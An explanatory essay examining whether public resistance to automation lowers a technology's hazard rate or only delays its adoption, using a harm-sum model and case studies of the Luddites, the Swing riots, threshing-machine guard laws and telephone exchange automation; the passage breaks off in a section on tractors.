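# Public resistance to automation: does it make the technology safer or only later?

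## What it would mean for resistance to make a technology safer

Public resistance to automation is any refusal, protest, strike, sabotage, lawsuit or political pressure against a machine that takes over a person's work, or against the way a company or government introduces it. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines around 1830. Since then, airline pilots, anaesthetists and residents of cities with driverless taxis have objected to machines doing work that people used to do. Resisters often say that the machine is dangerous, and some are right, but others are mainly afraid of losing their work.

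It is not obvious whether public resistance makes a technology safer, because a delay can save lives or lead to more deaths. A delay keeps people away from a faulty early version, but it also keeps them using whatever they had before, which may be worse. During the delay, engineers may find the fault in the workshop, or they may never find it because nobody is using the technology.

The *hazard rate* of a technology is the deaths, injuries or other harm it causes per unit of use, such as per flight, ride or mile. The *displaced method* is what people use until the new technology reaches them. Resistance acts as a *safety brake* when it lowers the hazard rate by changing the technology's design, rules or conditions of use, whether or not it also slows adoption. It acts as a *delay* when it changes when or how widely people use the technology but not the hazard rate.

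US road deaths show why the rate and the total need to be counted separately. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, report 44,525 deaths in 1976, or 3.35 per 100 million miles, and 39,345 in 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. The rate fell by almost two thirds, but total deaths fell by only about 12 percent because Americans drove far more.

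### Counting the harm

Total harm over a period is a sum over its years. For each year, multiply the uses of the new technology by its hazard rate, multiply the uses of the displaced method by its own rate, and add the two:

$$H = \sum_t \left( n_t h_t + m_t g_t \right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of uses of the new technology in year $t$ and $h_t$ is its hazard rate, while $m_t$ and $g_t$ are the same quantities for the displaced method. A delay shifts uses from the new technology to the displaced method, lowering $n_t$ and raising $m_t$, whereas a safety brake lowers $h_t$.

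Suppose people use a service a billion times a year for five years. The old method kills 10 people per billion uses. The new one kills 14 per billion at first, and that rate falls by 2 each year.

| Deaths in each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Launch at once | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| Two-year delay, improvement comes with calendar time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 44 |
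| Two-year delay, improvement comes only with use | 10 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 56 |
| Launch at once, design change cuts the starting rate to 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

Launching at once leads to as many deaths as never launching, since the two bad years cancel the two good ones. The effect of a two-year delay depends on where the improvement comes from. If it comes with calendar time, perhaps because suppliers elsewhere make better sensors every year, users skip the two worst years and six fewer people die. If it comes only with use, 14 people die in the third year, as they would have in the first, and the total rises by six. If half of the improvement comes with time and half with use, the delayed launch starts at 12 deaths a year and the total is 50 again.

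Delay does not make the technology itself safer in either case. If the technology improves with time whether or not it is used, its hazard rate on any given date is the same as it would have been without the delay. If it improves through use, delay makes the rate higher, at 10 in the fifth year instead of the 6 that an immediate launch would have reached.

The design change does much better than either delay because its benefit recurs every year. It would be worth making even if it took two years, people used the old method meanwhile, and all later improvement came only with use. The total would then be 44, six lower than with an immediate launch of the original design.

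The example assumes a fixed number of uses, but the use of real technologies seldom stays fixed. A cheaper or easier service attracts more use, so the hazard rate can fall while total harm rises. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, built a model of driverless cars that allows for this. The model's inputs include growth in miles driven, changes in the safety of conventional cars, the timing of driverless cars' adoption and their effect on demand for travel.

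The model's best-known result favours an early launch. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared launching cars 10 percent safer than the average driver in 2020 with launching nearly perfect cars in 2040. The early launch saved an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070, and the late one 580,000. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, so the figures are now useful mainly as an illustration of method. The result depends largely on the assumption that the new car is already safer than the driver it replaces, which leaves little to gain by waiting. Had Kalra and Groves started the cars above the human hazard rate, an early launch would have caused additional deaths in the first years, as in the example. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a single crash could stop the industry, and that this might lead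 to the most deaths of all.

### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Airbags improved after their launch. General Motors first sold them in the early 1970s, and manufacturers later changed early designs that endangered people who sat out of position. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and a government estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. If regulators had insisted on a harmless airbag first, some of the 320 would have lived and some of the 50,457 would have died. How many of each depends on whether engineers could have found the faults without crashes on real roads. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and benefits if people conclude that early adoption is worthwhile, but the large gap between lives saved and deaths is hard to dispute.

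Economists writing about AI have modeled the same difference. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and concludes that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only through use, and that wider use makes a warning more likely.

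The case for launching a technology early depends heavily on being able to withdraw it, as a simple example shows. Suppose one period of full use brings a benefit of 1, the damage is 2 if the technology turns out to be harmful, and the next period counts for 0.9 of this one. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 50 percent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to about 66 percent, because what the planner learns in the first period improves the decision in the second. If nobody can withdraw it, the planner should adopt in full at the start only when the chance of harm is below about 34 percent.

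Some harms, such as slow side effects, take time to appear no matter how many people use a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models learning from use together with learning from the passage of time. Its regulator does not know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from the public's. The regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome by capping how fast the technology may grow and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Popular resistance can work like a crude cap of this kind, but a strike or boycott has no rule for loosening it when the evidence is good.

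The date of a pause matters too, at least when the technology keeps changing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an analysis of pauses in AI development, includes cases where safety knowledge loses value as systems grow more capable. In one setting, only half of it survives each unit gain in capability. Much of what researchers learn during an early pause may then no longer apply, but a later pause leaves people exposed to the earlier hazards. Doing the safety research first is best if its yields are constant and the knowledge carries over in full.

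### Resistance as pain

All these models treat delay as a planner's choice. Resistance comes from people who are not in charge, and those in charge may learn from it where the trouble lies, which a planned pause would not show them. Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, built a theory on this idea. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (1995), he compared resistance to acute pain.

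Bauer compares resistance to a technical project with pain in a body. Pain signals that something is going wrong, draws attention to the spot, prompts a judgement on what the body is doing, and changes the activity so that it can continue. A walker with a stone in one shoe stops, takes the stone out and walks on. In Bauer's account, resistance likewise makes managers who had been thinking about cost and schedule look at what the objectors are pointing to and alter the project. *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, the closing chapter of the 1995 volume, claims that resistance is mainly useful to the process it disturbs, and that damage is possible but secondary. Bauer repeated the analogy in *Atoms, bytes and genes* (2015).

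Bauer's own evidence came from a narrow setting. The doctoral thesis *Resistance to Change* followed a software project in a Swiss bank and found that users' resistance had diagnostic value for the developers. The finding is believable, but this is an easy case for the theory because the people who resisted worked with the software and knew where it failed. A city resident who has never ridden in a driverless taxi lacks that experience.

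*Appeasing the Luddites*, a 1996 review in Times Higher Education, complained that the analogy "lacks elasticity", and it does fit poorly in places. A body feels its own pain, but when people resist a technology, one group is hurt and another decides what to do, which may be nothing. The strength of resistance is also poorly matched to the danger. Bauer observed that public fear responds to the size and controllability of a possible disaster more than to its probability. By his estimate, a person was probably likelier to suffer repetitive strain injury from a keyboard than contamination from nuclear fallout, yet resistance was strongest against nuclear power and weakest against computers. His comparison suggests that designers cannot identify the most likely hazards simply by looking for the loudest objections.

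Bauer also classified the effects of resistance. *Direct* effects fall on the project itself, as when Austria mothballed its Zwentendorf nuclear plant before it had produced any energy. *Indirect* effects work through something else, such as press coverage, a referendum or a new law. Effects are *foreseen* or *unforeseen* from the resisters' point of view. Bauer counted new institutions for public consultation among the unforeseen effects, along with safety standards higher than the nuclear industry had ever envisaged. Effects are *functional* if they make the project more viable in the long run and *dysfunctional* if they make it less so. A fourth distinction separates effects on the technology from effects on the resistance movement, which may grow, split or become discouraged.

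None of these categories is the same as "safer". A functional effect helps the project survive, but it may do so by calming the public without removing any danger. A safety rule that cuts the hazard rate but makes the technology too expensive to build is dysfunctional for the project, even if it protects the neighbours. Bauer's scheme is good at showing where to look for effects, but judging whether they did any good still requires the harm sum.

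Attributing an outcome to resistance is harder than classifying the outcome. Bauer warned that resistance does not determine its own consequences. Countries with similar resistance had quite different nuclear programmes, because legal traditions and the reactions of companies and regulators also shaped the results. He thought it more realistic to describe the influence as circular, with each round of conflict shaping the next. He also remarked that most researchers explain why people resist, and few study the effects of resistance. The gap has not closed; Fornstedt (2021), in *Innovation Resistance*, found that studies free of a bias towards firms and their innovations were still rare.

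### Resistance as self-interest

Economists have mostly been less generous about resistance. Mokyr (1992) argued in *Technological Inertia in Economic History* that a new technique lowers the value of the skills and equipment used with the old one. People who own these usually cannot win in the market, because the new technique is better or cheaper, so they turn to licensing, tariffs and safety regulation, or to strikes and arson. They also have a political advantage, because their losses are large and concentrated, which makes it easy for them to organise, while the gains are spread thinly over consumers who hardly notice them.

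Mokyr's examples include a Nuremberg coppersmith who improved the lathe in 1561. The city council, influenced by the red-metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft. Another example concerns safety directly. In the 1880s, as refrigerated railway cars threatened their business, American meatpackers pressed for federal inspection laws in the name of product quality. If safety arguments succeed, people will also use them to protect other interests.

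Mokyr did not think all resistance was harmful. He called most innovations duds that deserve to fail, and he named asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons and lead additives in petrol among the technologies whose costs had probably exceeded their benefits. In a later essay, *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), he suggested that more resistance might have helped American aviation after the First World War, when constant changes of model probably delayed a cheap standard aeroplane. But he also held that nobody can tell an improvement from a dud before trying it. Anyone who accepts this argument for learning by use will see most early resistance as a loss of information.

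Bauer and Mokyr disagree less than they seem to, because Mokyr's argument is chiefly about the motives for resistance and Bauer's is about its effects, and motives don't determine effects. Meatpackers who want to hamper a rival may leave the public with safer meat, while sincere protesters may leave it with another method that kills more people. Fornstedt (2025), in *Resistance*, treats resistance as a clash between two processes, without the observer ranking either higher in advance, which seems the right starting point for judging particular cases. Resistance makes a technology safer if it reduces the harm per use, and a self-interested union can achieve that as well as a disinterested one.

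### Slow adoption without any resistance

Most new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, whether or not anyone resists them. The share of possible users who have adopted the technology rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt it. In the simplest version, the rate of new adoption is proportional to the share who already use the technology multiplied by the share who do not, so adoption is fastest when half of them use it. Mokyr describes two reasons for the slow start. Some techniques, such as the telephone, are of little use until many people have adopted them, and average costs often fall only as producers gain experience.

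This slow start is easy to mistake for the effect of protest. Bauer reports that some researchers measure resistance by how late and how slowly a technology spreads. By that measure, every expensive or awkward machine meets resistance, even if the public never revolted against it, as with the slow automation of telephone exchanges.

Ordinary, gradual adoption also changes the total harm. In the example above, suppose that the new technology accounts for 10 percent of uses in the first year, then 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent. The five-year total is 45.6 deaths with calendar improvement and 55.5 with improvement of 2 per billion uses. Both totals are close to those for the two-year delay, even though this case involves no protest.

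### Three tests

An observer needs an answer to each of these questions before crediting resistance with a safer technology or blaming it for a late one.

1. *Did adoption come later?* The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the resistance. Useful evidence includes a similar place where people resisted less, or the plans that companies had made before the conflict began. High costs and the ordinary S-curve are the main rival explanations.

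2. *Did the design or the rules change?* The change has to come after the objection, and the makers must not have been planning it anyway. It may also be no more than a *reassurance feature*, a design change that makes users feel safer whether or not it lowers the hazard rate.

3. *Did the hazard rate fall because of it?* This takes figures for harm per use before and after the change, and some reason to rule out other causes. It is the hardest question to answer, since many technologies grow safer with age. Deaths per mile on American roads fell for half a century, and no single campaign, rule or device can claim the whole decline.

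Resistance makes a technology safer if it forces a change that lowers the hazard rate, even if the technology arrives no later than it would have anyway. If resistance only delays adoption, whether it saves lives depends on the method the technology replaces and on where improvements come from.

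## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832, English workers destroyed knitting frames, shearing frames, power looms and threshing machines in several waves. The largest were the Luddite attacks of 1811 and 1812, in the textile districts of the Midlands and the North, and the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, mainly in the farming counties of the South and East. Threshing machines maimed and killed people, but the rioters were fighting over work and pay. Parliament did not make owners fit guards to the machines until almost half a century after the riots.

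### What the Luddites wanted

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire villages, where framework knitters made stockings on rented frames for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Some hosiers had begun selling stockings cut from flat cloth, made on wide frames, and sewn up the back. The knitters considered these "cut-ups" a fraud on the customer. Women and apprentices could also make them with little training, which pushed down wages. The knitters objected to this use of the wide frame rather than to the machine itself. Randall (2006) points out in *Engines of Mischief* that they had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute.

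The first protests did no lasting damage. Early in 1811 men broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and took out the jack-wires, without which a knitting frame could not work. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers refused to give way, and on 11 March a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames. At Bulwell in November, attackers smashed a hosier's wide frames and left the standard ones alone. They signed their threatening letters "Ned Ludd", after an apprentice who had supposedly taken a hammer to his frame. In one letter they demanded work that was "full price full fashion".

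In Yorkshire and Lancashire the dispute was more plainly about jobs. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In April 1812 they failed to storm William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two weeks later gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. Lancashire crowds attacked power looms and burned down a mill at Westhoughton that housed about 170 looms.

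The government answered mainly with force. In early 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Randall cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers were available to deal with the disorders, and historians agree that the threat ended only with the mass hangings of January 1813. Negotiation achieved less. Nottingham's hosiers recommended a return to the old prices in March 1811, but they could not bind the firms that undercut them. The knitters then petitioned Parliament for a law against frauds in their trade, collecting more than 10,000 signatures within days. Parliament weakened the resulting bill, and the House of Lords rejected it. The bill was the closest the Luddites came to changing the rules for using a machine, and it would have protected wages and the quality of stockings.

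### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Farm labourers did it by hand with a flail through the winter, when there was little other work, and it could provide up to half of their winter income. The economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) calculate in *Rage against the Machines* that a horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times.

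On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties. Crowds attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threatening letters carried the name "Swing". The rioters also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, and small farmers joined them in calling for lower tithes. Some groups asked to be paid for the "work" of breaking a machine. In parts of Hampshire with few threshing machines, rioters wrecked workhouses instead.

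Griffin argues that machine breakers usually objected to the conditions in which employers used machinery, such as a slump or mass unemployment, and seldom to the invention itself. Farmers in West Sussex had been using the machines for almost forty years, so novelty cannot explain the anger.

Some farmers and magistrates raised wages and stopped the machines, though many of the increases did not last. Elsewhere troops and special constables put the riots down. Special courts in five counties sentenced 227 people to death, and five of them were hanged. The totals for all the affected counties were 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to Australia, according to figures Griffin reports from *Captain Swing*, the 1969 history by Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé.

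The letters, petitions and speeches that Randall and Griffin quote concern prices, wages, workmanship, jobs and food. They do not mention injuries, although the danger was known. In November 1811, while the Luddites were breaking frames in Nottinghamshire, a threshing machine in Suffolk tore the clothes off Mr Arthur Brooks, whose men stopped it just in time. The Bury and Norwich Post's comment on the accident, reprinted in Foxearth & District Local History Society's *Threshing machines*, a collection of local newspaper reports, was that the machine should be prohibited unless a skilled mechanic attended it. Resistance might have forced a safety rule of this kind, but the proposal came from a newspaper, and the crowds who broke threshing machines in Suffolk over the next few years did not take it up.

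### Machines and riots, parish by parish

Caprettini and Voth tested how far the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, most of them for farms on sale or to let, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. They matched these with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

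That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no other influence on rioting. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and the heavy clay soils of Britain were poor for wheat. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many machines as parishes with none, and roughly half as much rioting. Soil type had made no difference to unrest before 1830, and it was not related to population density, the mix of occupations or spending on the poor. If heavy soil reduced riots only by keeping machines away, then machines caused riots.

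The evidence for this is good, but the size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 more incidents for each additional machine, against an average of 0.3 per parish. The simple comparison, with controls, gives less than 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap partly to machines missing from the records, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where crowds attacked a threshing machine had ever advertised one. But missing machines can also inflate the soil estimate. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect of a real one would be nearer 0.7 incidents, still more than twice the average.

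The machines caused less unrest where other work was close by. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the closer half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, which had given labourers another way to support themselves. Caprettini and Voth call these simple comparisons suggestive, but the results fit the rioters' demands. If fear of injury had driven the riots, nearby mill work should have made little difference, because an unguarded machine was just as dangerous near a factory town.

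In a blog post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth concluded that governments should consider welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing the technology. That advice addresses the labourers' complaint, which was the loss of winter work.

### How long the machines stayed away

Resistance delayed several textile machines, but the length of the delay varied widely from place to place. Lancashire crowds burned early spinning jennies, which spun many threads at once, in 1768 and 1769, but the growing cotton trade soon absorbed the displaced workers and opposition faded. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of widespread use until the late 1780s, a delay of about a decade. After the Wiltshire cloth workers' strikes and arson of 1802, only the keenest manufacturers used gig mills and shearing frames for several years. Griffin draws these examples from work by Randall and other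 historians. They come close to a controlled comparison because the same machine met strong resistance in one county and weak resistance in another. But the counties also differed in other ways, and a carding engine that fitted easily into Yorkshire's small workshops threatened a specialised male trade in the West Country.

The Luddites gained less. By April 1812 most small Yorkshire cloth dressers had dismantled their shearing frames or had them smashed, and they did not try to reinstall them. The large mills, which were guarded, kept theirs running. In Lancashire, one firm at Middleton gave up its power looms after two attacks on its mill, but the weavers won no concessions on the use of the looms. In 1826, rioters in the same county broke about 1,000 power looms, so the machine had evidently spread. Its slow start before 1811 also had a technical cause. Edmund Cartwright invented a power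 loom in about 1787, and a factory fire in 1791 looked suspicious, but the loom did not become economic for coarse cotton until about 1811.

The Swing rioters did much better. Griffin calls the disappearance of threshing machines arguably their greatest success, because in many districts the machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. Farmers who repaired or replaced their machines risked arson for months or years. In Bauer's terms, this delay of about ten years was a direct and foreseen effect.

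Other causes may explain some of those ten years. The machines were expensive. *The Threshing Machine*, an article on their history, reports that some of the largest cost more than £1,000 in the early nineteenth century. Labour was cheap, and the radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that the machines were not profitable. Workers' attitudes also depended on labour conditions. In January 1831 the Bury and Norwich Post passed on a report that Scottish labourers refused to work for farmers who had no threshing machine.

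Evidence of a longer delay is thinner. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected by the riots. The abstract and conclusions of the article published in 2020 do not include this finding. At most, the evidence supports a delay of up to a decade in the worst-affected farming districts, with the riots as one of the main causes.

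### Guards on the machines

The *Factories Act 1844*, which became law on 6 June and took effect on 1 October, set the first general rule on guarding machinery. It required mill owners to fence off dangerous machinery securely, made failure to do so a criminal offence, and barred children and young people from cleaning mill machinery in motion. UK Parliament describes it as in effect Britain's first health and safety act.

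MPs, rather than machine breakers, led the campaign for factory law. In UK Parliament's account of the 1833 Factory Act, the leaders were Anthony Ashley-Cooper and Michael Sadler, who had support from some textile manufacturers. They wanted shorter hours, above all for children, and compared mill workers with slaves. Government inspectors then made the law work. One of them, Leonard Horner, administered it for 26 years, mainly in Lancashire, and Martin's *Leonard Horner* gives him and his colleagues much of the credit for its success.

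Employers' resistance weakened the rule on fencing mill gearing. The encyclopaedia entry *Factory bill* describes how an association of factory owners obtained an act in 1856 that limited the requirement to parts that women, young people and children were likely to touch. In the 1850s *Household Words*, the magazine Charles Dickens edited, blamed deaths on the practice of boxing off machinery only to a height of seven feet, according to a passage at Dickens Journals Online.

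No such rule applied to farms, and threshing machines returned without guards. In 1846 one caught the clothing of a woman of about 68 and mangled her leg so badly that she lost it. In 1853 a Suffolk labourer, David Scates, died when a spindle wound him around itself. The inquest jury hoped that his employer would cover the spindle. The judges at the Royal Agricultural Society's 1858 show warned that farm machinery was dangerous.

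Parliament took up the matter in 1873. According to Hansard, the record of its debates, the Earl of Morley told the Lords that threshing machines had injured 12 women and children in the previous year. He also said that people had pressed the government strongly for a bill, though he did not say who. That bill failed. In 1877 two MPs, Chaplin and Clare Read, made a second attempt, recorded in Hansard's *Threshing Machines Bill*. One opponent said that the common law was enough and that the bill would set a precedent without end. The answer was that injured labourers were generally too poor to sue. The 1877 bill ran out of time, and another reached the Lords in April 1878.

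Lord Walsingham, who introduced the bill in the Lords, said most of the accidents happened when men standing on top of the machine pushed the loose corn towards the opening with their feet before finishing work, and the revolving beaters dragged them in. He said a self-feeding device would be safest but cost about £20, while a simple rail that workers could raise and lower would cost 15 to 20 shillings and probably prevent 60 to 70 percent of accidents. The bill became the Threshing Machines Act of 1878, and Hansard records an MP in 1893 referring to threshing machine guards as already compulsory.

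None of the speakers in the debates of 1873, 1877 and April 1878 mentioned the riots. They talked about accidents and cited the laws on factories and coal mines as precedents. Farm workers' protests were still about money. About 80 men went on strike for higher wages at Newton in Suffolk in 1872, the year before the first bill, and the rector remarked that threshing had once given them six months' work a year.

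The Swing riots may have contributed indirectly to factory law. Caprettini and Voth say that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform, citing research on the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. According to UK Parliament's history, the battle for political reform did much to strengthen the will to regulate factories. Factory law then became the model for the act of 1878. But each of these steps had other causes, including the campaign against slavery, and the riots produced no ideas about how to guard a machine. The design and the rules did change, but there is little reason to credit the machine breakers.

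The delay did not help with the engineering either. A rail costing less than a pound needed no new science, and a carpenter could probably have made one in 1811, but farmers had no reason to fit it. The riots probably saved some limbs during the 1830s, because fewer machines meant fewer chances of an accident and a flail has no drum to pull a worker in. In the harm sum, the riots lowered the number of uses but left the hazard rate unchanged.

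It is uncertain whether the act of 1878 lowered the hazard rate. Walsingham's 60 to 70 percent was a forecast, and the speakers gave no figures for accidents per machine or per day of threshing. Serious accidents continued. In 1908, at a farm in Finchingfield, Essex, Harry Coote slipped, stepped onto the revolving drum of a threshing machine and died. A crowd of about 200 had destroyed threshing machines near the village in 1816.

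## Telephone exchanges: slow automation without a public revolt

The Swing riots were one of the main reasons threshing machines vanished from many English districts for about ten years. Automatic telephone exchanges also spread slowly, but they met no public revolt, so they are a useful control. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not close its last manual exchange until 1978. The switch endangered hardly anyone, so the case is mainly relevant to the first of the three tests, whether resistance delayed adoption.

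### What an operator did

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a light on the board showed that a caller was waiting, an operator asked which number they wanted. On some boards she could connect the call herself, but more often she passed it to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times she handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, and the second operator handled 800 to 1,000. Other operators set up long-distance connections, looked up numbers or sorted out calls that had gone wrong.

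In 1920 telephone operators made up about 2 percent of the American female workforce. Most were young, white and American-born, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. AT&T was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and about half of its staff were operators.

Strowger reportedly wanted to get rid of the operator because the one in his town, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. In the system that grew out of his invention, each turn of the subscriber's dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of selectors at the exchange to connect the call to the right telephone. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls.

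### Why AT&T took so long

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to investigate why the change took almost ninety years. At first only a few small companies outside AT&T's Bell System bought Strowger's switches, often for rural exchanges that struggled to provide operators round the clock. AT&T studied some of these exchanges and tested its own equipment in the early 1900s, but the machines saved little money and did not improve service. They took about ten more years to match human operators on speed and errors.

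In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended dial service for large cities with several exchanges, expecting it to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last place to change over was Santa Catalina Island, off California, with about 2,000 residents.

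Replacing the switch was not enough, because almost everything else in the business also depended on operators. City callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not dial a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could dial the first characters of the exchange's name. It also had to make dial exchanges work with manual ones, replace the telephone sets, print new directories and find other ways to help confused callers. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Preparing a single exchange usually took two to three years.

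Feigenbaum and Gross put the difficulty into a small model. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and customer service, and each of them also depends on call switching. The unit cost of activity $i$ is

$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\gamma_0 = \gamma_i)$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if it has not, and $\gamma_i$ is 1 if it has automated the rest of the activity and 0 if it has not. Automating either part saves $\alpha/2$. The firm saves a further $\beta$ when both parts use the same technology, whether manual or automatic.

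If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.15, doing everything by hand costs 0.85. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the mismatch costs more than the machine saves. Automating everything lowers it to 0.65, but requires the firm to buy machines for every activity. Whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha/2$, replacing only the operators loses money even if the switch is free. The model only illustrates the argument, since Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for AT&T.

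After 1919 the pace of automation depended mostly on the size of the market. A network with $Q$ subscribers has $Q(Q-1)/2$ possible connections, so a town with 500 subscribers has about 125,000 and a city with 50,000 has about 1.25 billion. If the cost of manual switching rises in line with possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, automatic switching saves about a hundred times as much per subscriber in the city. The adoption dates fit this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones.

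The Depression slowed the work, and wartime limits on copper stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to explain a sixty-year conversion. Conversion was also slow outside the private American monopoly. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's conversion lasted from 1912 to 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

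### What operators and subscribers objected to

Some subscribers disliked having to do the operator's work themselves. The telephone companies used newspaper and radio announcements, film previews and demonstrations to teach subscribers to dial. In many cities, the companies also raised charges when they introduced the dial, and justified the increase by the cost of the equipment.

The operators complained about losing their jobs. Newspapers reported the losses at one exchange after another, and the publicity led to government reports and then to hearings in Congress around 1940, where operators' union representatives faced AT&T executives. Feigenbaum and Gross describe objections about employment and convenience rather than danger.

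These objections seem to have had little effect on the timetable. In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to work out which of almost 3,000 cities had dial service by 1940 and when those cities first got it, then tested which features of a city predicted the date. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, the opposite of what we would expect if unions had held the machines back. Among the 332 cities that had it by then, the unionised ones changed over about two years earlier, though that gap could be due to chance. Strikes before 1920 made no clear difference, and population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other factor.

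An employer with organised workers may have more reason to replace them, but the test cannot show whether this is so. It measures organisation before 1920, and company unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s, so operators probably had little independent power left when most cities switched to dial. By the time of the hearings, dial already served more than half of Bell telephones. The hearings might have slowed later conversions in small towns, but the city data end in 1940, and small towns were also where the machines saved least.

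Mokyr expects workers with large, concentrated losses to organise easily. Telephone operators faced such losses, but according to AT&T's internal memos, turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so many of them would soon have left the job anyway.

### What happened to the jobs

The second study is mainly about the effect on women's work. Feigenbaum and Gross concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched to dial at once. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared 261 such cities that got dial service with more than 2,500 that did not, allowing for differences in population. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet later groups of young women were about as likely to have a job as before, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work made up for most of the loss. Employment did fall in the cities that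 suffered most in the first years of the Depression.

The women already working at the switchboards did worse. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross dealt with this by using family trees that users had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

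After a changeover, an operator was about 8 percentage points less likely to be in the same job ten years later. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who stayed in work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

The older operators had as real a grievance as the farm labourers who lost their winter threshing. But new entrants could find other work, which probably helps explain why the dispute never became a revolt. Similarly, Caprettini and Voth found that in 1830 threshing machines caused less unrest in parishes close to manufacturing towns.

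### Tractors and the usual length of the wait

The telephone exchange may be an unusual case because it belonged to a regulated monopoly. But farm tractors also spread slowly, among millions of separate owners. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Economists had long thought that farmers were too slow to switch. One estimate for the corn belt in 1929 was that for every farmer who had a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

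Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked how fast tractors would have spread without barriers to adoption. The farmer in their model chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land, can rent all of them freely, and faces no resistance from interest groups. They measured how tractors improved using the prices and features of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. They then used the actual prices, wages and interest rates for each year to predict the number of tractors.

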